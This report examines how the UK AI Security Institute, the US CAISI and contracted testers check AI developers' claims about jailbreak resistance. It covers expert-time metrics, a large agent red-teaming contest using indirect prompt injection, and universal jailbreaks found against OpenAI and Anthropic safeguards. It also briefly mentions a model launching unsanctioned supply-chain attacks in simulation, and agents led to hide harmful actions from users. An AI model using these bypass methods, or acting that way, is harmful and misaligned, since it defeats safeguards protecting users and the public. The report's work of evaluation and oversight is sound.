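# Government institutes and contracted testers as checks on AI developers' safety claims

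## Who tests AI safeguards, and what they are checking

Companies that build large AI models use safeguards to stop the models from helping with weapons, computer crime and similar harms. Developers train some safeguards into the model and add others around it. They publish claims about how well these safeguards hold up, and since 2023 outsiders have checked some of those claims by attacking the systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this work. Firms, non-profits and individuals do the rest, and developers pay some of them.

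OpenAI made a typical safety claim when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement if the tests are good. To check it, an outsider would first have to work out what OpenAI is claiming with these figures.

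### What safeguards consist of

If the owner of a cooking chatbot did not want it to give out dessert recipes, they could use refusal training, which means collecting thousands of requests for cakes and puddings and training the model to decline them. They could also add a classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful, in this case dessert requests or recipes. If the chatbot still wrote a meringue recipe, the classifier would block it before it reached the user.

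A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI system to produce something its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same system. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. For example, a developer might invite a group of experts to spend a week trying to get past the system's safeguards.

Real products combine these layers. OpenAI describes using trained refusals, then classifiers, then monitoring for abuse after the fact. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that look for cybersecurity requests and hand them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Fable 5 system card (the report a developer publishes at release about a model's abilities, risks and tests). These safeguards also block some harmless requests. A chatbot that refused everything would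 get a perfect score for refusals, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also measures how often a model answers harmless questions on the same subjects.

The difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks matters because developers mostly make promises about universal ones. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. It also conceded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually.

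People also disagree about how serious a given jailbreak is. In a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic proposed scoring four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. In one of the company's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

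### What "resists jailbreaks" leaves open

OpenAI's 91.5% figure covers only cyber requests, so it doesn't show how well a model handles requests about biology. Other testers cover more subjects. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tested two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Cyber requests also differ in risk. For Fable 5, Anthropic wants its classifiers to block ransomware and exploit development, allow debugging, and block much of the low-risk work in between as a precaution. A tester who gets the model to scan a public website has therefore bypassed a classifier without reaching anything that Anthropic much worries about.

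Developers' policies tend to set rules for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends rewriting each rule as a requirement on the safeguards, which in this case must prevent users from being *able* to use the model for cyberattacks. A tester can show that a requirement of this kind has failed. The guidance also asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming, since a safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not stop a well-funded laboratory. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as higher risk, so a tester with a new account and a tester with a flagged one face different limits.

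A refusal rate measures the response to single requests, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. That estimate is too pessimistic in some ways, because attempts resemble one another, companies ban accounts, and OpenAI's figure seems to cover only the model's own refusals and not the classifiers around it. Still, because attackers can retry, many specialists would rather know how much effort a successful attack takes. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that uses red-teaming to estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then feeds the estimate into a model of the risk. AISI counts the hours of expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. The non-profit FAR.AI measured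 it in dollars in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

The last gap is between versions of the system, and it is easy to miss because they share a product name. Before release, AISI tested whether Astra would launch attacks that nobody had asked for. It switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt with nothing in the way, as AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains. Testing a version of the model with some or all safeguards removed is called safeguards-off access. This access suits that test, but it would not show how well Astra's classifiers protect the public. The research group GovAI, in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, recommends that developers report on safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, because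 one model may have different protections on different platforms and for different customers.

### Why a developer's own test is not enough

Developers test their safeguards, often at length, and usually with a held-out test. The owner of the cooking chatbot, for example, writes 1,000 dessert requests, trains the model to decline 800 of them and keeps 200 back. If the model also declines those 200, it has learned something more general than the 800 requests.

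But the same person wrote both piles, with the same ideas about what a dessert request looks like. A pastry cook from another country would use dishes and phrasings that the owner never thought of, and the model may or may not decline those. An outsider's attack therefore tests whether safe behaviour extends beyond what the developer trained for. Part of OpenAI's evidence for Astra came from regression testing, which re-runs jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. This is useful, but by design it covers only attacks the company already knows about. Presumably for this reason, OpenAI also ran new automated attacks and used external testers.

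Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, argued in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. An overfitted model does well on the familiar questions without getting better at the task. Scale has an interest in making this argument, but overfitting is a common concern in machine learning.

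The best evidence that outside testers find weaknesses developers miss comes from Anthropic, itself a developer. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found several universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, one of which led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability. Anthropic had strong reason to look for these weaknesses itself, because it had built the system specifically to stop universal jailbreaks. The subtitle of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, mentions thousands of hours of red-teaming.

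Outside attacks have their own limits. A held-out test gives a rate that evaluators can compare between models. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but not how often people will encounter it. A failed attack proves even less, only that these testers did not find a way in with the time and access they had.

### The testers

The UK institute is the larger of the two government bodies. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. By February 2024 it had begun pre-deployment testing, which is testing models before their public release, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on chemical and biological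 weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, also said that the institute's work would not change. That was at least roughly true of its safeguard testing, since chemical, biological and cyber misuse were already among its priorities before the renaming.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the British lab's staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million. It reported funding of about $10 million for the US body in 2026. The British figure looks like a total rather than an annual budget, so the gap is smaller than it appears, but still wide.

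President Biden established the US body, also in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, but he kept the institute's testing role. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks.

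The name has since changed again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that not all of them have done so. By late October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its evaluations published up to mid-2026 use the older names, so CAISI is the name most readers will see.

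The third group, contracted testers, consists of firms, non-profits or experts who test a model under an agreement with its developer, usually for pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or vendors they select. This is an overstatement, since the two government bodies also test models, but they too need the developer's consent to see a model before release.

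### Four kinds of arrangement

Several kinds of tester can work on the same product. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on a later version of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming the system, along with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. These testers work on very different terms.

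Voluntary government agreements give the deepest access. For its 2025 tests, Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents and the classifiers' live scores. Testing need not follow product launches. OpenAI described AISI's red-teaming of its biological safeguards, which began in May 2025, as an ongoing collaboration. The weakness of these agreements is that they are voluntary. AISI has no regulatory power, and in September 2026 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from it.

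Under a paid contract, the developer picks the tester and usually the task. For instance, SC Media reported that the firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of a system with Fable 5's safeguards. That system used Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, so the result is better evidence about the safeguards than about the product customers got.

A bug bounty offers rewards for reporting flaws, either to the public or to invited participants. Fable 5's public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, and a private one drew 2,000 submissions. In Anthropic's experience, bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that need deep technical knowledge.

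Finally, some people test without permission. Anyone with an account can attack a released model, and no developer can stop them from talking about it. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around its safeguards, according to SecurityWeek. Such testers are more independent than anyone under contract can be, but they see only the finished product from outside, and only after its public release.

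### Questions to ask of any test

Testing arrangements differ so much that a result such as "testers found no universal jailbreak" means little unless you know five things about the test.

Who granted access? If the developer did, it could also have refused, and it may refuse next time.

A tester described as having "access" might have had the public product, an early prototype, the model with its classifiers turned off, or a different model with the same safeguards.

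"External testing" can mean twenty hours or a year of regular contact. Anthropic says that sustained work lets outside teams find more complex flaws than single evaluations do.

AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. The US centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). When the developer decides which test results to publish, it may engage in selective disclosure, releasing some results and withholding others so that the public record misrepresents the whole.

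Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. Unless someone attacks the repaired system again, the public has only the developer's word that the fix works.

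## The UK institute's results on more than thirty systems

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, giving the public a first broad look at what it had found in two years of testing. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

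AISI's main safeguards result is that it found a universal jailbreak in every system it attacked. It has evaluated more than thirty systems since November 2023, but it doesn't run every kind of test on each one and doesn't say how many had their safeguards attacked, so the number could be rather fewer than thirty. Even so, the result makes it harder for any developer to claim that its safeguards will keep experts out.

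AISI's jailbreaks also extracted information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. Accuracy matters here because a model might comply with a forbidden request and still give a muddled answer.

AISI compares systems by how long it takes to break their safeguards, because a pass-or-fail test wouldn't show which safeguards are stronger if every system failed.

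### Counting the hours

Suppose AISI wanted to measure the expert time to jailbreak for the cooking chatbot. The testers would first collect a set of dessert requests that the chatbot should decline. They would then time a specialist trying to get past its safeguards. A trick that produced only a meringue recipe wouldn't count, because the specialist would need one method that also worked for cakes, puddings and ice cream. Once the specialist had a candidate method, they would try it on the whole set and count how often the chatbot complied. If that share was high enough, the chatbot's score would be the number of hours the specialist had spent.

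AISI doesn't publish its cut-off for "high enough", and it withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. It accepted one jailbreak that worked 89% of the time, so the cut-off is no higher than 89%.

The measure depends heavily on who is attacking and what they already know. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) called it "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. He also said his team comes up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the testers are getting better, a system that takes as long to break as last year's has probably improved.

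Expert time also measures how long it takes to *find* a jailbreak, which someone has to do only once. The finder can then reuse it or post it online, and it will keep working until the developer notices and blocks it.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The report's main comparison is between two leading systems, Model A and Model B, released six months apart. AISI tried to get both to help with biological misuse. An expert broke Model A in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public, and it worked on 98% of requests. AISI had to develop a new, more complex attack for Model B, which took over seven hours and worked on 89% of requests. AISI puts the difference in effort at about 40 times.

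This is a big change, and Davies said he would have been very happy to hear of it in advance. However, part of the gap exists because the 10 minutes for Model A cover only finding and applying a known attack, not the time its inventor spent developing it. That's fair in one sense, since real attackers can look up public attacks too. But it means the ratio depends partly on whether each developer had dealt with published attacks, and not only on how hard it is to invent a new one.

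AISI timed only experts. It expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but it gives no figure. This gap is important for biology, where a novice is arguably the more worrying user because an expert needs the model's help less. The success rates also measure compliance, so a rate of 89% doesn't mean an 89% chance of getting usable help with a weapon. AISI warns that compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

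The biggest limitation is that the comparison involves only two models. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the result as a 40-fold improvement between model generations, which sounds like successive versions of one product. AISI describes them only as two leading systems. It also found that recent models from different developers can differ by a factor of ten on the same kind of request. If Models A and B came from different developers, much of the 40-fold gap could be a difference between companies rather than six months of progress. AISI doesn't explain why it picked this pair, and if it chose them for contrast, typical progress was slower.

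Even on the most favourable reading, an expert can break the better system in a working day. AISI argues that safeguards are still useful if they don't stop every attacker. The cost of building a system with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so someone will eventually offer that ability with weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when the ability becomes cheap and widely available to malicious users. AISI borrows the term "adaptation buffer" for this delay, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

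### Where protection is thin

Progress looks much less impressive outside the best-defended systems. The table combines AISI's published times with the approximate figures Davies gave in his talk.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B, biological requests | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Two developers' recent models, biological requests | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
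| One model, other requests and biological requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. For Models A and B, AISI measured the time until the jailbreak achieved a high rate of compliance, while the other times run until the jailbreak produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards.

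AISI attributes the differences between developers mostly to how much effort each company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which products it chooses to protect. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems.

The gap between types of request has a similar cause. A company may build a classifier for biological misuse only, which leaves everything else to the model's own refusals. Biology may also be easier to defend because it has fewer harmless uses, so a company can block requests more aggressively without annoying legitimate customers. Davies thinks this unevenness explains much of the public confusion about jailbreaks. A system card can show strong protection on the same day that people post toxic outputs from the same model, because the developer never put its best safeguards on that kind of output.

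Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Attackers can then cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifier that comes with the model, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. AISI saw some early promise in removing harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it, but considered it unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice.

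AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the report, but a second one doesn't seem to have appeared. On 1 December 2026 its website still directed readers to the first. Newer safeguard results have come out one model at a time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that non-biological requests had taken on one earlier model. Developers may have started to defend cyber as heavily as biology, but this is a guess, because AISI never specified which model or which non-biological requests the 10 minutes referred to.

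### Nearly two thousand attackers

AISI's red team is a small group of specialists. To see what a larger and more varied group could do, AISI worked with Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public attack competitions. Their joint paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), describes a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sponsored it.

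The targets were 22 models acting as agents, meaning they could use simulated tools as well as write text. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with rules for the agent to follow and a harmful result for participants to bring about. In one, the agent is a medical clerk that must never open another patient's records. In another, participants had to get a sales agent to charge $350 for insulin that was legally capped at $35 a vial. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts from AISI were available for appeals.

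Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but participants eventually got every model to show every type of harmful behaviour they tested it on. The paper also gives a higher average success rate of 12.7%, apparently because it counts successes per session and a session can include several attempts. This rate was 5.7% when participants attacked through the chat and 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page or a log file.

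Gray Swan and AISI then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, so one good attack can threaten several companies' products.

### Do more capable models resist better?

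AISI used the competition data to test whether more capable models are harder to attack. It compared how often the selected attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.097). When Davies started this work, some people had expected the problem to shrink by itself, because a smart enough model would understand what an attacker was trying to do and refuse.

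R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Here R² is 0.097, so GPQA scores account for just under 10% of the variation in robustness between models. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude, and more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack.

The sample contains only around twenty models, so a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.65. The effective sample is even smaller, because models from one company share training methods and tend to share weaknesses. The data therefore can't rule out a fairly strong link between capability and robustness, but they do support AISI's more careful statement that it hasn't yet seen strong evidence of one.

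*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a second estimate, from a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, the same strength as in AISI's data. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if there were no real link, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

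Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. This pattern doesn't hold between companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. A single R² across all companies can't separate the effect of capability from that of family and training. It also can't show why the stronger models within a family resist attacks better. They may understand attacks better, or their developers may put more safety work into flagship products.

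Data from more rounds of the second contest should help. Gray Swan has made it a regular event, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Training or classifiers?

Developers and researchers sometimes claim that safety training generalises to harmful requests the model never saw in training. The hours AISI reports are weak evidence for this, because they measure trained refusals and classifiers together. AISI credits both for the recent progress, citing Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed to the seven hours.

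The 30-fold gap between types of request on a single model is evidence against a strong version of the claim. If refusal training had made the model robust in general, non-biological jailbreaks should also have been hard to find. But the robustness was concentrated in biology, where companies had invested most, and did not spread far beyond it. This is consistent with a biology classifier having provided most of the protection, and also with the developer having trained the model especially hard on biology.

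A tester could separate the two by timing the same expert on the same model with the classifiers on and then off. AISI may be able to do this for some systems, since developers sometimes give it versions with different safeguards from the public product, but the Trends Report doesn't include such a comparison. The 20 minutes for open-weight models can't replace it, because an attacker who can edit the weights can remove the refusal training instead of finding a request that the training failed to cover.

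The Gray Swan competitions probably come closer to testing training alone. A classifier that looks for bioweapons questions wouldn't normally flag a request about overpriced insulin, so in most scenarios the model's own training was presumably the main defence. Determined attackers, competing for prize money over a month, defeated that training on every model. It might still generalise well to ordinary users' requests.

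AISI also found that, even within a single category of misuse, systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. These requests were undisguised, and neither the training nor the classifiers covered them. Unfortunately, AISI doesn't report how often this happened, which might be the most useful number in the chapter for assessing the claim that safety training generalises.

A more capable model can be easier to attack if the classifier monitoring it is less capable than the model and can't interpret the conversation. A developer who upgrades the model without upgrading the classifier may therefore lose some protection.

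### Models without names

The Trends Report doesn't name the models or companies behind its safeguard results. AISI says only that the report is meant to illustrate broad trends and not "to benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Another likely reason, though this is speculation, is that AISI has no power to demand access, and a company might be slower to offer its next model if a government report had named its last one as the system that broke in 30 minutes. That would explain why AISI is more willing to name models when it reports on capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names its models in the title, but AISI ran those tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, so the results can't show a company's safeguards failing. AISI does sometimes name a model when it reports a safeguard failure, as it did with the GPT-5.5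 jailbreak.

Because the Trends Report doesn't name the developers, readers learn that one developer's safeguards lasted ten times as long as another's, but not which developer to trust. Every company can let its customers assume that its own safeguards were the ones that lasted five hours. If a developer claims that its new model is much harder to jailbreak than the last, only AISI and the company itself can check, because the report doesn't give readers enough information to do so. The report serves AISI's day-to-day work with AI companies better than it serves transparency. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists transparency among the government's reasons for publishing, and also explains that AISI's findings feed into that work.

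Outside groups have been more willing than AISI to name the models they test. The joint paper with Gray Swan names models in its results and found Claude models the most robust. AISI's capability chart draws on the same competition but labels the companies Providers A to F. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also names the models that FAR.AI breaks.

AISI could also fix part of the problem by publishing the expert time, release date and types of request for every system whose safeguards it has attacked, while identifying the companies only by letter. Readers still couldn't check a particular developer's claim, but they could see whether the jump from 10 minutes to seven hours was typical.

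## Joint government tests of Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 to 2025

In its early work, AISI was more willing to name the models it tested. In November 2024 it and its US counterpart published test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including how often attacks got past its safeguards. This was the first time the two bodies had shared results from testing the same model before release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Both were still called the AI Safety Institute, so their joint reports call them US AISI and UK AISI.

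### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested a pre-release version of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during what they called "a limited period of access" before the model's release on 22 October. They didn't publish the number of days. They mostly used attacks that were already public or that AISI had written for the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with few or no changes.

AISI's main attack got the new model to comply with 77.8% of requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, on a single try, and 97.8% with five tries per request. The attack did little damage to the quality of the model's answers, with accuracy on a set of difficult science questions falling from 60.6% to 60.1%. A separate attack on Sonnet working as an agent raised compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

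AISI also used a private set of requests about crime, which it had written with advice from the Home Office. On these requests, the main attack worked 71.8% of the time on one try and 85.3% within five. If the tries had been independent, at least one of the five would have succeeded about 99.8% of the time, so some requests must have resisted the attack repeatedly.

The US institute used a language model to grade how helpful the answers to harmful requests were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of the answers scored 1. Under each of the four attacks the institute reported, at least half scored 4 or 5. Staff had calibrated the grading model against only 50 answers that they graded by hand.

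The main attack worked on 98.7% of HarmBench requests against the old Sonnet and 77.8% against the new one. AISI warned against reading the drop as progress, because it had tuned the attack to the old model and the attack may just not have transferred perfectly. Another known attack worked better on the new model than on the old one (35.7% versus 25.0% on a single try), while a third worked worse (19% versus 53% within 20 tries).

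AISI concluded that Sonnet's safeguards, like those of other public models, would not reliably stop determined people from getting harmful answers. The institutes warned against treating the results as a sign of whether the model was safe to release, and said that users with more time would probably get past the safeguards more thoroughly. The US institute also suggested that future tests account for the time and information an attacker needs, which AISI's later measure of expert time partly does.

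Anthropic saw the initial findings before it released the model, but the public didn't see them until 19 November, four weeks after the release. The report's chapter on safeguards lists no fixes, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic changed anything in response to the early findings.

For their next joint report, on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested only what the model could do in biology, cyber and software development, again during a limited period of unstated length. They didn't test safeguards, so they didn't check OpenAI's (2024) claim in the o1 system card of state-of-the-art results on some benchmarks for resisting known jailbreaks. They published the report on 18 December, 13 days after o1's release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

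The institutes didn't explain why they left safeguards out of their o1 tests. A likely reason is that the version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one, so a jailbreak would have shown little about the finished product. It could still have helped OpenAI improve that product, and in 2025 both institutes began attacking unfinished safeguards for that purpose.

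### Find, report, fix, attack again

In the 2025 work, unlike the 2024 reports, the institutes aimed to find flaws so that the companies could fix them. The companies published most of what is known about the results, so readers learned a fair amount about the fixes but never got another set of success rates like the one for Sonnet.

OpenAI has published the most detail, mainly about its safeguards against biological misuse. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two teams met roughly once a week from May 2025 until OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent (a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer) in July and GPT-5 in August.

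The early rounds used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds the testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. In the product's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system for further testing. So when the product came out, the public did not know whether the patches had withstood another attack.

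In the GPT-5 system card, published the following month, OpenAI reported that AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's classifiers still flagged the outputs from all but one, which got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the card.

OpenAI ran no new tests of its own on GPT-5's classifier models because they were the same ones ChatGPT Agent used. AISI's discovery suggests that this was a mistake, or at least that the earlier results didn't carry over as well as OpenAI had assumed. It's also possible that the classifiers were as good as before and GPT-5 itself enabled the new attack, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell.

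By September, OpenAI had counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules against users, and some to more classifier training. One group of flaws came from how OpenAI had configured the product, not from how well the classifiers judged biology. The configuration let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. A tester who examined only the classifiers would have missed these flaws.

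CAISI looked for ways an outsider could take over ChatGPT Agent while someone else was using it. It found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless, but then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. This is the only actual repair time either company published, and it concerns the security of users, not whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

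Anthropic's account has fewer numbers. The company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions and kept supplying newer ones. The institutes found flaws before and after deployment. Besides the jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure the system, they found a weakness that let attackers avoid detection entirely, which Anthropic says it has patched. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In September, Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards. It didn't publish the number of flaws, how long any of them took to fix or the result of any retest.

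Anthropic's statements about government testing of Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in August, are also somewhat confusing. In September, the company wrote that both institutes had tested the classifiers on models like Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. But its earlier *System Card Addendum* (2025) says that the company conducted no new pre-deployment evaluations with government partners for Opus 4.1, because the model was only a small improvement on Opus 4. Both statements could be true if the institutes tested the classifiers and not the new model. A customer who read only the September post would probably have thought that governments had tested Opus 4.1 itself.

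### What deeper access made possible

In 2024 the institutes attacked Sonnet much as a skilled outsider might. In 2025 they could see inside the defences and switch parts of them off, which let them look for flaws much more efficiently.

ChatGPT Agent has trained refusals and two classifiers. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower one reasons in writing about whether the answer is dangerous. An outside attacker whose request is blocked can't tell which layer stopped it or how close the attack came to succeeding. OpenAI let AISI read the slower classifier's reasoning and the company's internal policy on biological misuse, so AISI could see why an attack had failed and adjust it. OpenAI also disabled individual layers on request, so that AISI could study a layer that other defences would normally hide.

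Anthropic similarly provided a range of protected and unprotected models, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. They could also judge whether a jailbreak had succeeded by comparing the jailbroken answer with the one the unprotected model would give freely. Anthropic also shared a list of flaws it already knew about, which presumably saved the testers from rediscovering them.

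OpenAI also turned off its account-banning system, which would otherwise have kept locking AISI out in the middle of its work. As a result, AISI's attacks are better evidence of flaws in the safeguards than of what a criminal could do. OpenAI itself wrote that some of the failures would be much harder for malicious users to find.

For the same reason, if testers who can read the classifier's reasoning and ignore bans find nothing in a month, that is much better evidence of robustness than a month of failure by someone with an ordinary account. Neither company has reported such a result, and AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks through at least August 2025.

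Deeper access didn't make the testers fully independent. OpenAI supplied the specific biological requests for the safeguard tests on prototypes of ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic gave testers its lists of prohibited requests and its criteria for judging the answers. This is a sensible way to test whether safeguards work as their developer intends, but it can't show whether the developer has prohibited the right things.

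### What the institutes confirm

The institutes left most of the public reporting to the companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* came out a day after the companies' posts. It confirms that both companies gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and refers readers to the companies for the rest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements" from CAISI's work, but gives no figures and also refers readers to the companies' posts.

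In December, AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities including new universal jailbreak paths". This fits with OpenAI's figure of more than a dozen reports and suggests Anthropic's unpublished number isn't small, although one report may cover several vulnerabilities.

| Finding | Published by | Confirmed by an institute? |
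|---|---|---|
| Testers had non-public tools and safeguard details | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, by UK AISI |
| The work improved security | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, by NIST, without figures |
| Testers found universal jailbreaks at both companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, by Beaumont |
| OpenAI patched seven universal attacks | OpenAI | No |
| One jailbreak beat every layer on GPT-5 | OpenAI | No |
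| OpenAI fixed CAISI's two flaws within one business day | OpenAI | No |
| One jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its classifiers | Anthropic | No |

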